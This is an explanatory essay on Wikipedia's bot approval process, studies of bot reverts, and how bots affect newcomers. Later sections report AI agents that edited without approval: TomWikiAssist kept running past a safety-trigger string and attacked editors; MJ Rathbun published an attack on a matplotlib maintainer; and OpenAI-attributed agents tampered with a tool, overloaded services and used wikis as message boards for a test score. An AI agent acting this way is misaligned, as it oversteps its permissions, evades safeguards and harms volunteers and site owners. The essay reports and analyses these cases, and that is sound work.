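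In a trial, the bot makes a limited number of real edits, slowly enough for people to review them. The operator must check the edits and repair any mistakes. DannyS712 bot 33, a bot in Dalgali and Crowston's data, made 52 trial edits without an error. The group can extend a trial that reveals problems, or skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task, especially if it trusts the operator.

A member of the group then considers whether the program works and whether other editors want it, and approves or declines the task. If the member approves it, a bureaucrat, an editor who can grant certain account rights, gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. Fewer people will see the edits after that, so it makes sense to examine the bot beforehand.

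The approvals group decides which tasks bots may perform, bureaucrats grant and remove the bot flag, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. The approvals group has no authority over the operators themselves, so editors take complaints about an operator's conduct to Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures.

Editors have also argued about who should belong to the group. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that in May 2007 one editor proposed deleting the group as a "rather massive bureaucracy". The group survived and tried letting any qualified editor join, but stopped after a self-nominated member quickly approved a bot that broke the policy. Candidates now go through a seven-day public discussion, and a bureaucrat who has not taken part in it decides the result.

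### Why bots have separate accounts

A bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. Even at that rate, a bot running on its operator's own account could bring the account to 500 edits, the threshold for editing some protected pages, in 25 minutes.

Operators must run a bot from a separate account whose name makes clear that it is automated. The bot's edits are added to that account's edit count rather than the operator's. The policy's stated aim is to make automated edits easy to identify, but the separate account also stops operators from using a bot's edits to raise their own standing.

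A bot can receive administrator rights only if its operator is an administrator, and it loses them if the operator is stripped of the role. An operator called Tawker once jokingly defended the right of any editor with more than a thousand edits, human or bot, to run for the project's highest elected position.

The records of bots and their operators are only partly separate. A history of running bots well can help an operator get quick approval for the next one. Assisted editing, in which software suggests changes and a person decides on each, usually needs no separate account, so those edits count towards the person's own total. If someone edits this way very quickly or with little thought, the approvals group can require a full request and a separate account.

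Reviewers can also treat a high edit count as evidence in a bot's favor. Dalgali and Crowston quote one refusal in which a reviewer noted that "very experienced bots" with more than a million edits were already doing the proposed work. The count is reasonable evidence here because those bots had done the same narrow job each time.

### Complaints, blocks and withdrawal

Questions about a bot can remain after it is approved. In December 2006 the group took less than 40 hours to approve HagermanBot, which signed comments when their writers had forgotten to. Some users then complained that it added signatures before they had time to sign, and one who preferred to type a name by hand did not want a second signature. The operator had to change the bot after it was running.

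Editors with a complaint about a bot normally go to its operator first. Many bots have a stop button on their user page. If the operator doesn't respond or the problem is urgent, editors can ask an administrator to block the bot. Administrators can also block a bot for running without approval, going beyond its approved task or editing while logged out. If editors dispute the task itself, they can ask for a new review, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval.

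In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane traced how this process handled a malfunction. On 7 January 2019, RonBot added footballers to a maintenance category for players with no declared position, although many had one. Editors and bots undid 87 per cent of its edits from that day. Users reported the fault and asked for the bot to be blocked, and its operator began repairing the damage within a few days. Newcomb and Mangane suggest that Wikipedia needs a clearer way to report such faults.

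### What predicted approval

Dalgali and Crowston collected 100 requests for bot approval in the spring of 2019 and compared the successful ones with the rest. When they considered several features together, only whether the bot was automatic or manual (operated by a person) predicted the result. Manual bots had about one-twelfth the odds of approval that automatic bots had (an odds ratio of 0.085). At that ratio, if an automatic bot had a 75 per cent chance of approval, a manual bot would have about a 20 per cent chance.

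Human supervision should make a bot safer, but an editor can often do the same work without a bot by using AutoWikiBrowser, an assisted editing program. Discussions of refused requests mentioned AutoWikiBrowser more often than discussions of approved ones did, sometimes because reviewers thought it was the wrong tool for the task.

The number of pages a bot would edit and the number of times it would run each month made no significant difference to whether the group approved it. The researchers also compared the words in the descriptions and found no sign that the kind of task mattered. For example, two bots from one operator corrected formatting errors, but the group approved one and refused the other because its corrections depended too much on context.

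Discussions of approved bots lasted 21 days on average, compared with 12 for the rest. Dalgali and Crowston suggest that the group takes more time to choose the most valuable bots. A simpler explanation is that successful requests usually have to go through a trial, while reviewers can refuse hopeless ones at once. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers took the other features into account.

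They also found that words about harm were not among the most common words in the discussions, although harmlessness is the policy's first requirement. They recommend that operators list possible harms before a trial. HagermanBot's approval discussion is evidence for this recommendation, since nobody raised the bot's effects on other users. The word counts are weaker evidence, because a reviewer who checks 52 edits for mistakes is looking for harm but may not use the word.

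### Nine kinds of bot

In *The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia*, Zheng, Albano and colleagues (2019) examined what approved bots do. They read the descriptions of 200 bots, listed 25 functions and grouped those that often occurred in the same bots into nine roles. They then labelled 500 bots by hand and trained a program to classify all 1,601 bots registered on English Wikipedia in February 2019.

| Role | Work | Example |
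|---|---|---|
| Generator | Creates articles and redirect pages | Rambot |
| Fixer | Repairs links, files, text and formatting | Xqbot |
| Connector | Links articles to other editions and sites | Citation bot |
| Tagger | Adds notices, ratings and categories | AnomieBOT |
| Clerk | Updates statistics and maintenance lists | WP 1.0 bot |
| Archiver | Files old discussions and clears test pages | Lowercase sigmabot III |
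| Protector | Detects vandalism, spam and other violations | ClueBot NG |
| Advisor | Suggests work to editors and welcomes newcomers | SuggestBot |
| Notifier | Delivers messages and newsletters | NoomBot |

A bot can have several roles. AnomieBOT had 69 separate tasks, and ClueBot NG reverts vandalism and warns the person responsible. The program classified most roles well but was unreliable for advisors, partly because the training data contained only ten of them.

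Fixers were the most common type of bot and made the most edits. They could easily inflate an edit count with trivial changes, such as removing extra spaces. The bot policy limits this by generally forbidding purely cosmetic edits, which change nothing for readers or for the running of the site. Such edits still add entries to page histories and to the lists of changes that editors review.

A type of bot can quickly lose its purpose. In the year after links between languages moved to Wikidata, the number of active connector bots fell by 54 per cent and their edits by 90 per cent. Successful bots can also displace others. English Wikipedia had 18 active anti-vandalism bots in 2008, but only eight after ClueBot NG arrived in 2011.

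### Creating articles in bulk

Few bots generate articles, but those that do can change the number of articles in a Wikipedia edition faster than any other kind of bot. Wikipedia's first bot, Rambot, began in October 2002 by turning American census data into articles about counties and cities. A program with a template and a table of 1,000 towns can produce 1,000 articles, and each counts as much toward the total as one that took a person a month to write.

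People often compare language editions by their number of articles, so an edition can easily rise in the rankings by using a bot to write them. Lsjbot, run by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, wrote short articles about species and places in Swedish and in two languages of the Philippines, Cebuano and Waray. *Wikipedia bots* cites a 2014 Wall Street Journal headline that described 10,000 articles as a good day's work for Johansson. The Cebuano edition eventually had more articles than any other except English, although it had only a small community to maintain them.

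*Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that software generated more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. One user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Standards differ because dozens of editions have their own approval process for bots, while the smallest rely on a global one.

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on bulk creation by requiring approval before anyone uses automated or semi-automated tools to create articles on a large scale. The community later extended this rule to other pages meant for readers. It never defined "large-scale", but nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 pages. Lsjbot reportedly created at least 200 times that many a day.

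Since 2022, most mass-created articles must also cite at least one independent, reliable source that covers the subject in some depth, which a database entry would rarely do. The policy suggests creating pages in small batches, or placing them in a project's working area until people have reviewed each one. Both alternatives help reviewers keep up with the new pages.

### Years of mutual reverts

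A bot may do its approved job properly and still undo another approved bot's work. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) looked for such cases in 13 language editions of Wikipedia, from its launch in 2001 until about 2010. They identified 1,549 bots and searched for edits that restored an article to an exact earlier version. They counted each such edit as a revert of whoever had made the first edit after that version.

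Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted one another an average of three times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much the bots edited. Bots reverted others less often than people did, relative to how much they edited.

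The timing also differed. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges continued for years. To describe these exchanges, the researchers counted the times *r*ᵢ that bot *i* had reverted bot *j*, and the times *r*ⱼ that *j* had reverted *i*. They then calculated

imbalance = |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)

reciprocity = turning points / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ − 1),

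where a turning point is a change in which bot does the reverting. If two bots take turns for four reverts, the imbalance is 0 and the reciprocity is 1. If one bot makes all four, the values are 1 and 0. Bots' exchanges were more balanced and reciprocal than people's, which suggested long, unresolved fights.

Tsvetkova and colleagues attributed disagreements between bots to volunteers creating bots individually, "without a formal mechanism for coordination with other bot owners". Most involved bots that maintained links between languages, and the researchers believed that these disagreements ended when those links moved to Wikidata. In the interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Floridi said more generally that without rules that promote collaboration, even good mechanisms may not produce good outcomes.

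### How Geiger and Halfaker reclassified the reverts

Wikipedia already had such rules, and Geiger and Halfaker doubted that the bots were fighting. The 2017 study's method would count Addbot's removal of redundant links as 146,614 acts of conflict, although the community had approved all of the removals in advance.

Their main example of a misunderstood revert involves redirects, pages that forward readers from one title to another. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations". An old redirect still pointed to the previous title, so Xqbot updated it within five hours. Later that year, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Both bots ran the same code for the same purpose, but DarknessBot's edit counted as a revert of Xqbot's because it restored an earlier version of the page.

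Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven Wikipedia editions from 2001 to 2016, of which 561,936 were in articles. Half of the reverts in articles came more than 62 days after the original edit. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot did not respond on the same article.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that bots often reverted each other in turn, because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles. If Xqbot updates a redirect after DarknessBot on one page, and DarknessBot updates one after Xqbot on another, the two appear to be reverting each other in turn even though neither has responded to the other.

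Geiger and Halfaker then sorted the reverts by the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. They studied individual cases, found wording that identified a type of work, applied it to all the reverts, and checked a random sample of the matches. They repeated this with what remained until they had more than 60 patterns. The results for English articles were:

| Type of revert | Share of reverts between bots |
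|---|---|
| Maintaining links between languages | 49.4% |
| Fixing redirects | 45.2% |
| Updating notices about protected pages | 1.2% |
| Other routine work | 1.5% |
| Identified fights | 1.4% |
| "Revert" in the summary | 0.4% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% |

Counting the last three categories as conflict in all seven editions gives an upper estimate of 4 per cent. For a narrower estimate, the researchers kept only cases where a pair had more than one revert on the same page and the revert came within 180 days. That left 3,007 cases, or about 0.5 per cent.

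The narrower estimate for English counts 2,245 suspected fights among 244,793 reverts between bots in articles, or 0.9 per cent. This share could be low because the 2013 move to Wikidata, which came after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues had studied, added many routine reverts. Bots reverted each other 99,694 times in English articles that year. But dropping all of these reverts from the total, while keeping every suspected fight, raises the share only to 1.5 per cent.

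Some genuine conflicts between bots remain. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot wrote links in a longer form than necessary and FrescoBot shortened them, for 41 rounds. In July 2016, a faulty version of Cyberbot II removed references that AnomieBOT then restored, producing 396 reverts on 15 pages. The original study was therefore right that useful bots can undo each other's work for years, but wrong to use the total number of reverts to measure how often this happens.

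The reclassification depends on accurate summaries, but Cyberbot II kept reporting that it was "rescuing" sources while it deleted them. Geiger and Halfaker were long-standing Wikipedians who had both worked for the foundation that runs the site, though they published their code and samples for others to check. In every conflict they found, other Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved the problem. Newcomb and Mangane later examined four bots over three weeks and found no conflict, but they counted only reverts within 24 hours, so they would have missed a slow dispute like Mathbot's.

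Revert counts also leave out arguments between people about what bots should do. One disagreement over Mathbot's links to redirects and disambiguation pages (which list subjects with similar names) lasted two months and filled 17,500 words before editors reached a compromise.

### What the process costs and assumes

Debates that long are unusual, but even ordinary requests can be slow. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval* shows that DoggoBot 10, proposed on 2 March 2023, was still in trial almost a year later. Reviewers and operators are volunteers, and operators must keep answering questions and fixing faults for as long as their bots run.

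This effort can still save Wikipedia's reviewers a lot of time, but only when one decision covers thousands of similar edits. If reviewers had spent ten hours on Addbot's request, that would have been about a quarter of a second for each edit it reverted. In the earlier Stack Overflow example, experts needed ten hours to check 60 machine-written answers.

A bot's task has to be narrow. Wikipedia's bot policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from correcting spelling or grammar, because the right correction often depends on context. An AI agent may have no fixed task to review. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes one that chose its own subjects. Since March 2026, editors have barred articles from including text generated by language models, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

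The bot also has to keep behaving as it did during the trial. A trial of 52 faultless edits is weak evidence by itself that a bot is reliable. A bot that made random errors in 5.6 per cent of its edits would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing, and would make about 560 errors in its next 10,000 edits. Reviewers can be more confident if the bot follows a simple rule that they understand, but a later change to the code can still introduce a fault, so they need someone who can fix it.

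RonBot's operator was available to repair the damage in January 2019. When the operator later died, Wikipedia deactivated the bot. Under the policy, a bot loses its approval for inactivity only if both it and its operator have done nothing for two years. A bot that keeps editing after its operator leaves may therefore run until someone notices a problem and asks an administrator to block it.

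## AI agents that joined volunteer projects without permission

When RonBot malfunctioned in 2019, editors knew who ran it, and its operator repaired the damage. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia without applying for approval. The account was an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's language model Claude through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created articles called "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight".

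The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then stated on its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its facts and sources. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

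Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked there what the account had been for. The agent answered at length and named its operator. When an editor posted the string again, the agent kept writing. It accused the editor of using a slur ("clanker") and of harassment for posting the string, and called requests for its operator's identity a personal attack. The block kept it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

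*The Interrogation*, which the agent TomWikiAssist published on its own blog on 12 March 2026, calls the block "fair" but objects to the questioning that followed. The post leaves out the complaint. The agent also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to warn other agents about the string.

### What people had told the agent to do

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that Jacobs had told the agent to contribute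 to articles it found interesting.

| What the agent did | The part people played |
|---|---|
| Edited Wikipedia | Jacobs told it to |
| Chose which articles to write | Jacobs gave a general direction and the agent picked the subjects |
| Published its edits | Nobody reviewed them first |
| Kept running when an editor posted the string again | Jacobs had apparently changed its code |
| Complained about an editor's conduct | No known suggestion from anyone |
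| Blogged about the block | Jacobs may have suggested it |

The entry about the code rests on an editor's reading of the agent's public code history. The entries about choosing subjects and publishing edits rest largely on the agent's own post, and a language model can write a plausible explanation of its conduct that omits the instructions behind it. A log of what Jacobs typed would be better evidence. Still, a person probably helped the agent both resist the string and protest publicly, so the case is a poor example of a machine defending itself against human editors.

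The agent's promise to take responsibility for its sources also meant little. Editors can ask a human contributor to fix mistakes and can withdraw that person's privileges. Jacobs was the person who could take responsibility for TomWikiAssist, but according to the agent's post, he learned of its edits the same way the editors did.

The Wikipedian also points out that the agent had published what it gave as its operator's full name, although Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity. Editors could not be sure that the name was right, or whom to hold responsible for publishing it. An ordinary bot request would have avoided this problem, because the approvals group needs to know which Wikipedia account runs a bot, and that account can use a pseudonym.

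### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Another agent built with OpenClaw, using the name MJ Rathbun, had earlier submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The change was meant to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, refused it, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him personally.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every new code contribution, to limit the work for its volunteers. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it and measuring the likely gain than it would have taken to write the code. Letting an agent complete it would have taken away a beginner's chance to learn how the project works and perhaps stay.

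Matplotlib was using the task to train a contributor, so it mattered who did the work. This answers the objection that maintainers should judge only the code. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having. One reader replied that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for that reason.

Before the agent's operator came forward, Shambaugh considered two explanations for the attack. A person might have asked for it, or told the agent in advance to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the attack might have resulted from the agent's "soul" document, a file of instructions that shapes an OpenClaw agent's personality. The default version tells an agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. The agent can also rewrite the file as it runs, so its instructions may drift from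 what its operator wrote. Shambaugh suggested that a model with such instructions might treat a refusal as an attack on its purpose and respond with an indignant post.

Shambaugh thought it made little difference which explanation was true, because in either case one untraceable person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a person had very probably directed the attack and that treating the two explanations as equivalent lets users pass off deliberate misconduct as a software error. Shambaugh is right that the harm to the target is the same, but the commenter has the better case on prevention. If an operator ordered the attack, the remedy is to hold the operator to account, but if it came from a file that the agent had rewritten, operators need to supervise their agents more closely and OpenClaw's defaults may need to change.

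The attack partly worked. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. This is the impression of someone personally involved, not a survey. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article with AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted the error. Shambaugh's name will stay attached to the accusations, while MJ Rathbun had little reputation to lose.

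### English Wikipedia's rule on language models

Wikipedia's editors were already debating what to do about agents when TomWikiAssist appeared. A discussion that began in mid-February drew more than 140 comments. Some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" covered AI agents. Others replied that an agent could work at a person's pace and never look like a bot. An agent that made 20 edits a day would resemble a keen volunteer, and after 25 days it would have the 500 edits required to edit more of the protected pages.

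On 20 March 2026 English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that forbids using language models to generate or rewrite the content of articles. The earlier guideline had banned them only from writing new articles from scratch. Under the new one, editors may still use a model in two ways:

- They may ask it to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, provided that the model adds no content of its own.
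- They may use it to help with translation. According to Particle News' *English Wikipedia bans AI written article text with narrow exceptions*, they must follow the site's translation rules and be able to check the source language.

Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that the guideline passed by a vote of 40 to 2 and that TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the change. TomWikiAssist had already been blocked under the bot policy. The guideline covers text in articles, so it doesn't seem to prevent an operator from seeking approval for an AI agent that does other work.

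Supporters mainly argued that agents could create a lot of work for editors. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an agent can run all day and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one who uses a language model. Clean-up takes hours, and errors that editors miss may end up in the training data of later models. Stack Overflow's moderators had made a similar argument about volunteers' time. Barkeep49, an influential editor, also valued human writing for its own sake and hoped that readers would come to see its advantages.

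Jacobs told Nieman Lab that editors were ignoring new tools and seemed "quite disoriented and terrified" by the agent. A better argument for his side is that a blanket ban also excludes good contributions. The Wikipedian judged "Long Bets" a competent summary, though not good enough to survive expert scrutiny. But neither Jacobs nor the agent had arranged for an expert to review it. David Lovett, a veteran editor, criticised the guideline as not strict enough.

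Editors' ability to enforce the ban is also doubtful. They must rely on human review because detection programs are unreliable, and under the guideline, they should not punish anyone for writing style alone. That rule protects people from the kind of false accusations that troubled Stack Overflow, but it also helps agents that hide what they are. On 19 March, the day before the guideline took effect, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made machine-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through residential internet addresses, which can make automated traffic look like a household's. It stopped without protest, and editors blocked it.

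In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales still supported keeping AI out of direct editing. He said that newer models invented facts less often but that the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He thought agents could help by alerting editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss. Volunteers, not Wales, set the rules for each language edition. Spanish Wikipedia bars AI from creating or expanding articles and doesn't allow the English edition's exceptions.

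### Agents that Wikimedia attributed to OpenAI

TomWikiAssist's purpose was to help write an encyclopedia. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that other agents had used its sites for different purposes. The Foundation believed OpenAI had operated these agents, and had searched for them after reports that OpenAI's agents had misused other websites.

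Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's statement at length. Nobody had sought approval for any of the agents' edits. Almost all of the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which are set aside for practice, and none appeared on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation believed they were meant to make the tool fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. The Foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data, or used its sites to coordinate with one another.

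The traffic may have done more harm than the edits. The agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of facts. The Wikimedia Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

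OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity, according to Dunya News' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents 'tied to data service disruption'* (2026). Two days after the statement, OpenAI told a Russian news agency that its continuing investigation had not established any effect on Wikimedia's service in May, as RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible because the Foundation claimed only a possible contribution and OpenAI had not ruled one out.

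Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, argued that the burden falls on the wrong people. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes her as saying that the Foundation already pays for the extra traffic, which can also shut out human visitors if it overloads the servers. Volunteers and security staff have to find and undo whatever the agents do. Smaller sites may not have anyone who can investigate, and might never learn why their servers slowed down.

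### Why blocks and lost points have little effect

According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that its agents had used wikis as message boards. This followed reports that they had done so on a dormant German site while pursuing a score on a test. A wiki can't change such a score, and nothing in the Wikimedia Foundation's findings suggests that the agents on its sites were trying to gain edit counts or privileges.

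A block stops an account from editing. The threat of one also discourages human editors from misconduct, because they could lose years of accumulated standing, but it does not discourage an agent with an outside goal. Wikipedia's block kept TomWikiAssist from writing more articles there, but the agent could still publish its complaints elsewhere. Matplotlib's refusal of the code protected the library but left the maintainer exposed to an attack on a site that the project did not control.

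Reputation matters more if the outside goal depends on a trusted account. For example, an operator who sold favourable edits to companies would lose income if Wikipedia blocked an account that had taken months to gain access to protected pages. The agents that Wikimedia described had no such account to protect, because they needed only pages that anyone could edit and data that anyone could request.

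An operator may still care about legal costs or public criticism. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that US senators from both parties had recently raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. A site would then have to show whose agent caused the damage, which the Foundation found difficult even with its own security team. The Foundation asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for non-profit site owners to identify, so that the owners can choose how those systems use their services.

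## What resident bots do to human participation

An unapproved agent such as TomWikiAssist may last only a few days, but a bot that a community accepts can work alongside members for years. In *When Bots Join the Team*, Shi and Gong (2026) describe two accounts of how such a bot affects those members. Under the displacement account, the bot takes over work that used to bring people into contact. For example, two volunteers who shared the chore of updating a project's software have one less reason to talk. Under the infrastructure account, the bot does the chore so predictably that people can plan around it, get in each other's way less and keep working together.

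### Software projects before and after their first bot

Shi and Gong tested these accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. They followed 2,991 projects for two years before and two years after each adopted its first bot, between 2016 and 2025. Most of the bots did routine technical work. The most common, Dependabot, was the first bot in 1,200 projects. It proposes updates to the outside software that a project relies on.

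To find out whether the same people kept working together, the researchers compared the set *A* of people active in one month with the set *B* of people active in the previous three:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If five people are active in April, eight were active from January to March, and four were active in both periods, there are nine people in total and the overlap is 4/9, or 0.44. Both counts exclude bots. The average of this overlap and the share of contributors still active three months later rose from 0.224 in the year before adoption to 0.400 in the year after.

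A conflict cascade is a chain of at least two overwrites within 30 days in which each contributor changes lines that someone else has just edited. The rate of these cascades fell by 64 per cent, from 0.642 to 0.229 for each month that a contributor was active. In the month of adoption alone, the estimated fall was 18 per cent.

Every project in the sample adopted a bot, so the data can't show what would have happened without one. Conflict had been rising just before adoption and may have subsided anyway. Shi and Gong point out that conflict fell below its earlier level and that the other measures jumped in the same month. They accept that another change, such as the arrival of a new maintainer, could have happened at the same time, and call their results "precisely timed associations".

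The rise in overlap has another possible cause. The cascade rate can be calculated only for a project with active contributors, and 580 projects had a rate in the year after adoption but not in the year before. These projects seem to have started or revived at about the time the bot arrived. If their overlap went from zero to the average of 0.4, they would account for about 0.08 of the 0.176 increase. The fall in conflict doesn't have this problem, because the researchers calculated it from projects with a rate in both years.

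Cascades were also rarer in projects where bots joined more of the discussions. This association shrank from −0.354 to −0.015 when the researchers controlled for how steady and how specialised the human contributors were. They interpret this to mean that bots reduce conflict by strengthening the human team. The same result could also arise if steady teams had less conflict for other reasons and used bots more.

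### Noise in code review

A team can become steadier even as its members talk less. Shi and Gong cite a 2022 study by Mairieli Wessel and colleagues, which they consider the most rigorous causal work on the subject. It found that code review bots reduced human communication about proposed changes, although projects accepted changes faster. Some of the lost messages were probably reminders that nobody misses, but others may have taught newcomers something.

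The interviews by Wessel et al. help explain why people might withdraw. Of the 21 developers interviewed, 12 complained that bots introduced noise. One had worked on a project where 30 bots commented independently, and another missed important comments from people among the automated ones. A third described getting a notification a few minutes after submitting a change and returning to the page expecting to answer a person's question, but finding a bot's welcome message. Some developers dealt with the noise by turning off a project's notifications, which also cut them off from the people working on it.

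Three interviewees thought bots could intimidate newcomers, but they disagreed about what newcomers need. One developer believed long automated messages were mainly useful to newcomers, while another worried that newcomers would find even one or two of them overwhelming.

These interviews can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers looked for people who had posted about bots and for projects that used at least three, so they were likely to find strong opinions. The complaints are about things a project can change, such as how often a bot comments, and several developers had already reconfigured or redesigned their bots.

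### When ClueBot NG stopped working

Shi and Gong suggest that removing a bot would be a good test of whether a community depends on it. Wikipedia had such a test in the first half of 2011, when ClueBot NG, its main anti-vandalism bot, stopped working four times for days to weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compares how quickly Wikipedia reverted bad edits with and without the bot during this period.

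ClueBot NG normally reverts edits within seconds, and no other tool could do this as early. According to The Signpost, the median time before a revert nearly doubled while the bot was down. Other editors and programs at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually reverted the usual proportion.

ClueBot NG's outages are better evidence of the bot's effect than a comparison before and after its adoption, since editors did not choose when it would fail. Readers saw vandalism for longer because the bot was down. The outages were too short to show whether volunteers would have tired of the extra work, or whether new ones would have joined because there was more to do.

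By mid-2012, ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month. If a person needed 30 seconds to find and undo each one, the bot was saving volunteers about 333 hours a month. Editors also learn very little from removing obscenities, so this is a strong case for the infrastructure account.

### Well-meaning newcomers and automated rejection

The tools that protect Wikipedia from vandals can also drive away people who mean well. English Wikipedia's active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examines why, using a sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers read each person's first edits without knowing their date and judged whether the person was trying to help. The study classed anyone judged to be trying to help as a "desirable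 newcomer", even if their edits were not good enough to keep.

Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent. The proportion of newcomers who were desirable stayed fairly steady from 2006 onwards, so newcomers had not suddenly become worse.

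The researchers then used a regression to estimate how a revert affected a desirable newcomer's odds of staying, controlling for the year, the number of edits in the first session and other factors. An ordinary revert multiplied the odds by *e*^−0.50, or 0.61. A revert made with an automated or semi-automated tool multiplied them by a further 0.12. A newcomer with a 20 per cent chance of staying would have about a 13 per cent chance after an ordinary revert and about a 2 per cent chance after one made with a tool.

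The estimate for tools is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for that further factor of about 0.01 to 0.97. In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers of every kind, the factor was 0.51 with a much narrower interval, but that sample included vandals, who are more likely to trigger a tool and less likely to stay.

Reverts in the first session can't explain most of the decline in newcomer retention. Even if every reverted newcomer had left and all the others had stayed at the 2006 rate, the increase in reverts would have lowered the share who stayed by only about 3 percentage points. The share actually fell by 14 points. Deleted articles, warnings and later reverts could account for some of the rest. Tools made none of the reverts of desirable newcomers in 2006 and 40 per cent by 2010, so they must have had most of their influence after the decline began.

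People also made most of the decisions behind these tool-based rejections. They used programs such as Huggle, which shows an editor one suspicious edit after another and lets them reject each with a click. When newcomers asked about a revert on the article's talk page, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56 per cent of the time in 2010. Editors who used Twinkle, a tool that works inside the normal web page, replied 53 per cent of the time on average, and Huggle users replied 7 per cent of the time.

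The large difference between Twinkle and Huggle suggests that speed matters more than automation. Huggle's users had usually moved on before the newcomer asked anything. The major bots could not reply at all, yet 918 newcomers tried 2,250 times to start a discussion after a tool had rejected their work. In a University of Minnesota statement, *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*, Halfaker said newcomers had to get past an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection".

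The benefits of rejecting edits have to be weighed against these losses. In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, an earlier study of 400,000 revisions, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl concluded that reverts strongly discourage editors, but that Wikipedia still gains more good work from reverts than it loses. The exception that worried the researchers most was a newcomer reverted by a much more experienced editor.

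### Which bots' messages go with staying

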